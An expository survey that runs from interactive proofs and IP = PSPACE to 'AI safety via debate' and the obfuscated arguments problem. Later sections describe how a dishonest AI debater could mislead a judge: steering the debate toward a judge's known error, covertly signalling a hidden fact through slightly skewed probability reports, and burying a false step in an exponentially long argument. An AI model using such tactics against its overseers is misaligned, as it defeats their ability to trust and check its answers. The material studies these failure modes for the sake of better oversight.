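Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). They report that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than the written certificates of NP. Few expected an interactive proof that an arbitrary formula has no satisfying assignment. Sumcheck provides one, because the prover only has to show that the number of satisfying assignments is zero. Seinosuke Toda proved that being able to count solutions is enough to decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so all of these problems have interactive proofs too.

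According to Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006), the result dates from 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir extended it to PSPACE on 26 December. Shamir's proof deals with formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate, such as "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that x₁ and x₂ differ". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, so a protocol for this problem yields one for every problem in PSPACE.

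The quantifiers also turn into arithmetic. If P(x) is the polynomial for the part after the quantifier, "for all x" becomes P(0)·P(1), and "there exists x" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). Sumcheck removes one variable at a time from a sum. The prover could in principle remove quantifiers the same way, but each one can double the degree in the remaining variables. Katz bounds the degree by 2ⁿ·3m for n variables and m clauses, and a polynomial of that degree would be too long for a verifier to read.

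The short formula above shows how the degree grows and how to reduce it. "x₁ and x₂ differ" becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has degree 1 in x₁. Applying "there exists x₂" gives 1 − x₁ + x₁², which has degree 2. The truth of the formula depends only on the values at 0 and 1, where x₁² equals x₁, so we can replace x₁² with x₁, which leaves the constant 1. "For all x₁" then gives 1·1 = 1, so the formula is true.

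Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables. Alexander Shen later simplified the proof by treating the replacement as an extra operation, which the prover has to justify like any other. If P is a polynomial in x, the reduced polynomial is P(0) + x(P(1) − P(0)). To justify a claim that the reduced polynomial equals v at r, the prover sends P, and the verifier checks that P(0) + r(P(1) − P(0)) = v. The verifier then picks a new random r′ and asks the prover to justify the value P(r′). Katz adds up the chances of escape over all steps and gets (3mn + n²)/q. For the sizes in the earlier example, that is 139,000/q, and the number of rounds rises from 100 to 5,150.

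Every problem that has an interactive proof with a single prover is in PSPACE. The possible conversations about an input form a tree, and each finished conversation scores 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. We can then work backwards, giving each point where the prover speaks the highest score among its branches and each point where the verifier speaks the average. The score at the root is the best chance any prover has of getting the claim accepted. The tree has exponentially many branches but only polynomial depth, so a computer can explore it one branch at a time with polynomial memory. The same calculation finds the prover's best replies, so even an optimal prover needs only polynomial memory.

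The large number of rounds is probably unavoidable. The proof that y is not a square needs only a fixed number of messages, but Lund and colleagues point out that a similarly short protocol for counting would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

### Why a low degree spreads hardness and exposes lies

Lund and colleagues worked with the permanent of a matrix instead of formulas. The permanent of an N × N matrix is the sum of the products of entries over all ways to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column. It is the determinant without the minus signs. If rows are workers, columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant had shown that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even when all entries are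 0 or 1.

Modulo a prime p, the permanent of an N × N matrix is a polynomial of degree N in the entries. This matters for average-case hardness, because a program that computes the permanent correctly for most matrices can be used to find it for a matrix A on which the program fails. We choose a random matrix R and run the program on A + R, A + 2R, ..., A + (N + 1)R. Each of these matrices, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the program is probably right about it. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most N, so we can recover it from its values at these N + 1 points and set t = 0 to get the permanent of A. If N = 10 and the program is wrong on 1% of matrices, the probability that all 11 answers are right is at least 89%, and repeating the procedure makes the result as reliable as we like.

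Lund and colleagues credit this approach to Richard Lipton, who built on work by Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum. It is a random self-reduction, like multiplying y by a random square. If no small circuit computes the permanent for every matrix, then every somewhat smaller circuit is wrong on at least a fraction 1/(3(N + 1)) of all matrices. The hardcore lemma concerns yes-or-no questions, so we apply it to the binary digits of the permanent. If small circuits could predict every digit on almost all matrices, together they could predict the permanent itself. At least one digit must therefore be hard on average, and the lemma gives that digit a hardcore set. This argument is weaker than the one for quadratic residues, where everything with Jacobi symbol +1 was hardcore, because this reduction needs all N + 1 answers to be right at once.

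Anyone who knows enough values of a low-degree polynomial can compute the rest. This property spreads the hardness and also makes the answers checkable. A program that is right almost everywhere can therefore be made right everywhere, and a prover that lies about one value must lie almost everywhere to stay consistent. A judge can use random matrices to question a prover even if the judge's own tests fail on them.

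In the protocol for the permanent, the prover first states the permanents of the N smaller matrices that remain after deleting the first row and one column. The verifier multiplies each by the top entry of its deleted column and checks that the results add up to the claimed total. If the original claim is false, at least one of the N new claims must be false too. Following all of them down to single entries would take on the order of N! steps, so the verifier merges them two at a time. For two matrices C and D with claimed permanents c and d, the prover sends the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 are c and d, picks a random a, and keeps only the claim about C + a(D − C). If either of the two claims was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false.

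For an N × N matrix, Lund and colleagues use a prime p between N! and 2·N! and prove that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below N³/p. For a 10 × 10 matrix, that is less than 0.03%.

### Instance checkers

In the permanent protocol, the verifier asks only for permanents of other matrices. It can work out the coefficients of the polynomial in x by asking for enough values. A program that is supposed to compute permanents can therefore take the prover's place. The result is an instance checker, also known as a program checker. Mori and Itoh credit the idea to Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*.

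Given a program and a matrix A, the checker acts as the verifier and puts its questions to the program. With high probability, it correctly reports either that the program's answer for A is right or that the program gets the permanent of some matrix wrong. If the program is right about A but wrong about other matrices, the checker may give either report. The checker doesn't need a second, trusted program or any knowledge of how the first one works. Answers to easier questions help to check a harder one, as on the ladder of questions in *Outcome Indistinguishability*.

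This works only when the honest prover can answer every question by solving the problem under examination. To prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover in the sumcheck protocol has to count satisfying assignments, which seems much harder than deciding whether one exists. Lund and colleagues asked whether another protocol could work with a prover that only decides satisfiability, which would provide an instance checker for NP-complete problems, but they left the question open.

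They also considered what would happen if a circuit of polynomial size could compute permanents. The prover could then send the circuit, and the verifier could run it to generate the prover's side of the conversation. A faulty circuit would not help a dishonest prover, because the protocol is sound against every prover. The proof would be a single message that anyone could check later.

### Bringing the honest prover down to polynomial time

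In the example with 100 variables, an honest prover that adds up the terms one by one must add 2⁹⁹ of them for each value of its first polynomial. A faster method may exist for a particular formula. But by the simulation argument, a prover of feasible size that worked for all formulas would yield a feasible circuit for counting satisfying assignments, and hardly anyone expects such a circuit to exist. A secret like the factors of N would not help the prover either when someone else has chosen the formula.

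Problems solvable in polynomial time could conceivably have an efficient prover, but the older protocols did not provide one. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) reports that the older protocols' honest provers take more than polynomial time even on problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory. Those protocols turn the whole computation into one algebraic expression. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol instead checks a circuit layer by layer, starting at the output.

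Let V₀ be the values of the gates in the output layer, V₁ those in the layer that feeds it, and so on down to the input. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below, so for a gate g in layer i,

Vᵢ(g) = Σ [add(g, k, l)·(Vᵢ₊₁(k) + Vᵢ₊₁(l)) + mult(g, k, l)·Vᵢ₊₁(k)·Vᵢ₊₁(l)].

The sum runs over all pairs of gates k and l in the layer below. The function add(g, k, l) is 1 if g adds the values of k and l, and 0 otherwise. The function mult is defined the same way for multiplication.

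The protocol extends each of these functions to a low-degree polynomial, much as arithmetisation extends a formula. Suppose a layer has four gates, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with the values 3, 1, 4 and 1. The simplest extension is

3(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + 4a(1 − b) + ab,

which gives the right value at each label and is also defined at every other point (a, b). If a prover changes the last value from 1 to 2, the extension changes by ab, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Modulo 101, one wrong gate therefore changes the extension at 98% of all points.

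The prover begins with a claim about the output. Applying sumcheck to the formula for Vᵢ reduces a claim about one point in the extension of a layer to claims about two points in the extension of the layer below. The verifier merges these into a claim about one point, using a method similar to the one for merging permanents, and moves down a layer. At the bottom, the verifier only has to evaluate the extension of the input, which it can do itself in nearly linear time.

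For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n input bits, the honest prover takes time polynomial in S. The verifier takes time n·poly(d, log S), and the two exchange d·polylog(S) bits. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in a single run, the verifier always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2.

The verifier saves a lot of time on shallow circuits, which have few layers for their size and correspond to computations that many processors can share and finish quickly. When each step has to wait for the one before, d can be close to S, and checking the computation may take the verifier as long as running it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that every problem in P still has a protocol of this kind with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that needs only logarithmic memory, but this verifier doesn't necessarily save time.

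Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system from the protocol. Sumcheck is hard to apply to decimal calculations because it tests exact equality, and computers usually round the results. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately H. The verifier allows an error of δ in each round. If the prover's initial claim is off by Δ, the chance that the verifier misses the error depends on δ/Δ, so the verifier is likely to catch large errors but may miss small ones.

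### The verifier needs the computation written out

In the layered protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the extensions of add and mult, which describe how the circuit's gates connect. It can't read the whole circuit, because that would take about as long as running it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require circuits with a short description, which a machine with little memory can expand into the full wiring. Even then, computing the extensions may take the verifier too long, so it asks the prover for the values and checks them with a simpler version of the protocol.

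For an irregular circuit without a short description, the verifier can do the time-consuming work before it sees the input. It reads the circuit once, evaluates the extensions at random points, and keeps only these few results. Reusing them for another proof would compromise soundness, even with a different input, so the verifier has to repeat the preparation with new random points for each proof. Each preparation takes as much work as the computation itself.

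Sumcheck has a similar requirement even for a verifier with plenty of time. In the example, the verifier caught the prover by computing f(10, 5, 7) from the formula x₁x₂ + x₃. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that the classical results all assume an explicit mathematical description of the computation, such as a Turing machine. If f were a black box that accepted only 0s and 1s as inputs, the verifier could not get a value at (10, 5, 7) and could not carry out its last check. This is one way to see why the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it does not carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

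## Debate between two unbounded provers

Debate uses an opponent where sumcheck uses polynomials. This second prover wins if the claim fails, so it looks for the lie and leads the judge to it. The judge therefore doesn't need randomness.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, motivated the game with tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good result. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw that a person would miss. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach something a person can judge.

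Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through concedes the debate. The debate stays short because the debaters choose one line of argument to follow instead of covering them all, so the judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures.

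The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true with human judges is an empirical question, but if the judge never makes a mistake and the debaters have unlimited computing power, it can be answered with complexity theory.

### One turn for every quantifier

The judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and reads the question and everything the debaters write. On its own, H can decide only problems in P. If Alice may write one message x, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept, and the problems that can be decided this way make up NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice can win when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further turn adds a quantifier, so a fixed number of turns gives a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the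 question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

The proof uses formulas with alternating quantifiers, as Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE does. Consider the claim

there exists x₁ such that for all x₂ there exists x₃ such that (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ and x₃ differ).

Alice argues that the claim is true and Bob that it is false. Alice sets x₁, Bob sets x₂, Alice sets x₃, and the judge evaluates the part in brackets. Alice can win by making x₁ true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does, and then making x₃ the opposite of x₂. If she made x₁ false, Bob would make x₂ false and win. If x₁ and x₃ swap places in the quantifiers, Alice must set x₃ first. The claim is then false, and Bob wins by giving x₂ the same value as x₃.

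The eight settings of the three variables are the leaves of a tree, and the judge evaluates only one of them. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, and the judge still evaluates only one. One leaf is enough because the debater with the right answer has a winning move at every turn, whatever the opponent does. If only one leaf is false, Bob reaches it every time because he knows where it is, while a verifier that followed a random path, as in the weakened version of sumcheck, would almost never reach it.

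### Exactly PSPACE, even with a black box

A computation with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, so the judge cannot replay it. Suppose Alice claims that a machine gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one within k steps, where a configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine. She writes down the configuration at the halfway point. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one half of the run, and Bob picks that half for the next round. After about log₂ k rounds the dispute concerns a single step, which the judge can check. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so about 1,000 rounds are enough.

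Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six:

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge adds Alice's two counts in each round, then checks at the end whether 15 is prime. A debate over all numbers of up to 100 bits takes 100 rounds.

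Debate with a polynomial-time judge cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can explore the tree of possible debates as it does for conversations with a single prover, except that it takes the lowest score at Bob's turns instead of the average.

Both directions of the theorem go back to *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981). It covers machines that alternate between two kinds of branching, one that requires at least one branch to accept and one that requires all of them to. These machines can decide in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can decide with polynomial memory. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes the result as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge names the winner. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on this game.

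Complexity theorists had also studied competing provers under the name of refereed games, in which the judge exchanges private messages with each prover. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. They also report Feige and Kilian's proof that one round of such a game decides exactly PSPACE, while polynomially many rounds decide EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Secrecy matters here, unlike with a single prover. According to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games, the version in which the judge's coins are public decides only PSPACE.

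Competition can also make protocols shorter. Kol and Raz's protocol checks a circuit with s gates by exchanging only polylog(s) bits with two provers, at least one of whom must be honest. In the layered single-prover protocol, the number of bits exchanged grows with the number of layers. The honest prover in Kol and Raz's protocol still runs in time polynomial in s.

The proof that refereed games can decide all of EXP relies on arithmetisation, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes. The debate theorem does not need arithmetisation, so it relativizes. If the computation queries a black box, the halving still ends at a single step. When that step is a query, the judge makes the query and compares the reply with Alice's. The judge only makes queries that the computation could have made, so it never needs a value like f at (10, 5, 7). The argument works for any black box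 whose queries have polynomial length, and human judgment can be modelled as such a black box.

### What the honest debater has to know

The proof assumes that the honest debater can always tell which subclaim is false, however hard that is. To dispute the right half in the prime example, Bob has to know that there are two primes between 8 and 15, not three. With 100-bit numbers, he has to know how many primes are in a range of about 2⁹⁹ numbers to make his first choice. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ here. For quantified formulas in general, every known method takes exponential time.

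The limit from the simulation argument does not apply here, because it depends on the size of the honest debaters and the theorem places no bound on their size. Debate can then settle any question in PSPACE on which the judge alone could only guess, but perhaps nobody can build the debaters this requires. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. If the debaters are bounded, a dishonest one may present a false argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

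Even strong debaters may run out of turns, so Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose a debate over who wins a board game allows 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle, then play to delay her defeat while Bob tries to win within the limit. If he fails, the question stays undecided, and Alice has given a good reason why. Debate would be useless, however, if debaters could always succeed by pleading ignorance.

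### Reading digits from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. Before the debates, they trained it on randomly chosen pixels from the inked part of the digit. It classified 59.4% of digits correctly from six such pixels and 48.2% from four.

In the debates, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but not alter them. The players were search programs, not trained networks. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate the results.

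In one version, the liar had to announce its digit in advance, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. The liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games and won if any of them succeeded. In the other version, the liar announced nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, lie not announced | Honest wins, lie announced |
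|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results for debate are averages over who moves first, since moving second is an advantage. The fairest comparison is between random pixels and debate without an announcement, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. In that comparison, debate improves on random pixels by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Making the liar announce its digit adds another 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six, because the honest player can then pick pixels that rule out that digit.

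The judge in this experiment had enough computing power to read a digit, since its network came from a standard tutorial on classifying complete MNIST images, but it lacked information. Most AI systems were still weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues used debaters that know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters that think better. The results show that an honest choice of evidence can beat a dishonest one, but the experiment did not test debate with a judge that sees the whole question and cannot work out the answer, as on a hardcore set. The liar also had fewer options than Alice has in the prime-counting debate, because every pixel it showed was genuine.

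Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they only played informally.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read millions of bits. If the judge is a person, this reading could be the most burdensome part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the reading is necessary. Let f be a yes-or-no function of n input bits. Two debaters who know the input x take turns writing bits, one arguing that f(x) is 1 and the other that it is 0. The judge then reads individual bits of x and of the transcript, choosing each based on the bits it has already read, and gives a verdict. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f),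 is the fewest bits the judge must be able to read so that the debater with the right answer can always win. The transcript can be any length, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final value is wrong, at least one gate has a value that does not follow from its inputs, and Bob writes down the number of that gate. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs. Hence

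DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. If the circuit is shallow, the debaters can instead take turns choosing a path from the output gate down to one input bit, and the judge reads at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit.

Cross-examination also works on the judge's computation. After an ordinary debate about a problem in PSPACE, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one he claims is wrong. If the judge's circuit has m gates, a new judge needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n. Conversely, every function with debate query complexity O(log n) belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string for each input length. PSPACE/poly is therefore exactly the class of functions that debate can decide with a judge who reads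 O(log n) bits.

A judge cannot do much better, because if f depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. The procedure of a judge that reads at most ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ points at which it reads a bit. If ℓ were less than log₂ n, there would be fewer than n such points, so the judge would never read some of the input bits in any debate. A judge that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time still needs to read log₂ n − 3 bits.

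For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that reading around 20 bits of such an input is enough, however complex the problem, but their theorems do not prove this. The upper bound is 43 bits if the judge's circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, both tiny compared with the input. Raising the lower bound would be difficult, because a proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that it also requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound known on circuit size for an explicit problem is about 5n.

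The debaters do the computation so that the judge doesn't have to. In the example with n² gates, Alice writes down 10¹² values and Bob has to check them all. The judge then decides the debate by checking one gate, comparing three bits with a truth table.

### When the last judgment is wrong

A judge who compares three bits with a truth table doesn't have to rely on opinion, but if the leaves of the tree are human judgments, some of them may be wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such errors, since it assumes a judge who has limited computing power but never makes mistakes.

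A judge's low error rate is little protection, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards a mistake. Suppose a judge recognises every prime below 128 but believes that 91 is also prime, although it equals 7 × 13. Alice correctly claims that there are 31 primes below 128. In each round, she truthfully reports the count for each half of the remaining range, and Bob disputes the half that contains 91. After seven rounds only 91 is left. Alice says it is not prime, and the judge rules against her. Bob can win this way every time, even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers.

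Similarly, in the MNIST experiment, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but successful lies in the debates were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy, for example, to pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

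Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several human judges. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but not if most of them share a mistake, such as believing that 91 is prime. Irving and colleagues also worry that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. It is also unclear whether a dispute about a judgment that weighs many pieces of evidence together can always be reduced to a dispute about a single piece.

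Debate can go wrong even if every leaf judgment is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with many arguments, so it can choose one that also serves another purpose. In their example, a debater argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance was the cause, although nobody has asked about the cause. Every statement may be true and the verdict correct, but the judge may still form a belief that the debate never tested.

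The paper's theorems address a narrower question, which is how much a debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Holland and colleagues use a protocol from the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which allows for human judgments that vary at random. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If Bob challenges the report, the judge checks it by sampling, with some tolerance for error. Alice can signal the hidden fact by making all her reports slightly too high or slightly too low.

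Holland and colleagues prove that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if she shifts each probability by an amount Δ below 1/(16d). Here d is 150·K, and K limits how strongly small changes in the individual judgments can affect the final answer. With K = 1, Δ can be up to about 0.04 percentage points. Over T rounds, the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the fact. At the largest permitted shift, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. Bob can catch smaller shifts if the rules let him challenge Alice's average error over many rounds, but the judge then has more to check.

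These results measure what the transcript reveals, not whether the judge draws a false conclusion from it. The paper is motivated by misleading framing, but its theorems do not establish how often such framing would work. Framing still matters for the leaves, because a person who has read a slanted selection of true statements may judge the next one differently. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by choosing the judge. For every problem in PSPACE, the right answer wins with some judge H. If the judge is a person, H is whatever that person would decide after reading the transcript, including any effect of the framing. The best strategy is then to argue for whichever answer can persuade that person, whether or not it is true.

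## Factoring and the obfuscated arguments problem

The theorem that debate decides PSPACE assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step in an argument. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI had people play the debaters. They found that a dishonest player could often build a false argument whose flaw neither player could find, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

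### Experts, lay judges and a book of physics puzzles

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments of late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem well debated its answer in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The gap in knowledge between debaters and judge represented the one between a very capable AI system and its human supervisor.

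The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

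At first the debaters wrote free text, and the team planned to collect verdicts from workers hired online, who tended to rush. But debates remained unreliable even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Whenever a debate failed, they tried to identify the dishonest tactic responsible and write a rule against it. They also screened judges with a short test, which required getting all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that judges would be attentive but still find the debate problems hard.

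| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Ignoring questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides list a few short claims and objections, and the next round concerns only one of them |
| Using a word in two senses | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Making true claims with a misleading implication | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
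| Returning to the same question to prevent an ending | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| Overstating probabilities | A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident errors |

The cross-examination rule came from debates in which a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but no such increase occurs. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent attacked. Under the new rule, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it cannot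 tailor its answer. Because people cannot be copied, the team suggested that a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

The scoring rule is needed because a judge who just picks the forecast closer to the outcome rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

### An argument that neither side could fault

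These rules did not help against arguments that were too long or confusing for the debaters themselves. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets would travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not say where. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

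In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a debater could deliberately build such arguments for, as far as they could tell, every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps defend the wrong answer. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many plausible falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

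The method also works in pure logic, so it does not depend on physics. Let F be a false claim, and let A be any statement that, as far as the debaters know, is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater derives F from two premises, "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, "A implies F" is false, since F is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, because logic counts an implication with a false condition as true.

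The debater can split each premise again. "A" follows from "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A", where B is another statement as likely to be true as false. Splitting the other premise in the same way gives four premises, of which exactly one is still false. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million premises, one of which is false, and the debaters do not know which.

Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one with a few flawed steps among so many sound ones that a random search would hardly ever find a flaw. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument goes wrong. A correct argument can look much the same to a judge, because it may also be long, a single error may ruin it, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there is an error somewhere without knowing where. In both cases, one debater defends the whole argument,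 while the other concedes that each step is probably right but insists that at least one is wrong.

The team's attempts to write out honest arguments illustrated how little information the judge has. One argument for a correct answer had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement about any of its final claims was whether the claim was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. This small difference matters because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

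The experimental evidence is thin. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can do this in practice. They had constructed a number of such arguments and looked them over, and the method seemed to work, but they had not systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws.

### An easy question with hopeless subquestions

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with two large prime factors that are very hard to find. In their example, the dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors in two. Splitting it into ten parts makes the numbers easier to follow.

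Let N be a 2048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes, p and q, with p the smaller. Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can quickly discover that it isn't. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave remainder 1. For N = 77, the remainder is 9, so 77 is not prime, but the calculation does not produce the factors 7 and 11. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea by using random numbers instead of 2. Each random number shows that a composite N is composite with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that 20 of them all fail is less than one in a trillion.

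Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and √N is about 10³⁰⁸. Alice divides the range from 2 to √N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. The reasoning is valid, since N would be prime if all ten claims were true. But p lies in one of the intervals, so exactly one claim is false. Alice places the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, p is equally likely to be in any of the ten.

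Bob knows that one claim is false, but he has to choose which to dispute. Alice divides the interval he chooses into ten again, and they continue for about 308 rounds, until only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides N, and Bob wins only if it is p. If he picks at random in each round, his chance of winning is about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Bob can improve on this, but not by enough. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that anyone who knows the first half of the digits of p can efficiently compute the rest, so Bob needs luck only in the first 154 rounds or so, which gives him a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴.

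The simulation argument rules out debate only on questions that are too hard for the debaters, so it does not apply here, because the original question is easy for both of them. Alice wins because she can replace the easy question with subquestions that are hardcore for both Bob and her. If either of them could always pick the right interval, they could factor N by doing so 308 times. The difficulty of factoring rules this out for feasible debaters. It is a stronger assumption that they cannot do noticeably better than guessing in the early rounds, but nobody knows an efficient method that does. If Bob were unbounded, he could factor N and win every time.

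Sumcheck avoids this difficulty because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a random challenge probably exposes the lie. Alice's argument, by contrast, is false in only one of ten intervals, then in only one tenth of that interval, and so on.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob can present the Miller–Rabin result with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she cannot find, just as Bob cannot find p. But the proof is short, and the judge may realise that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring N. Alice's failure to find one is then evidence that the proof is sound, even though Bob's failure to find p is not evidence that N is prime. The judge had much more difficulty comparing the arguments this way in the physics problems.

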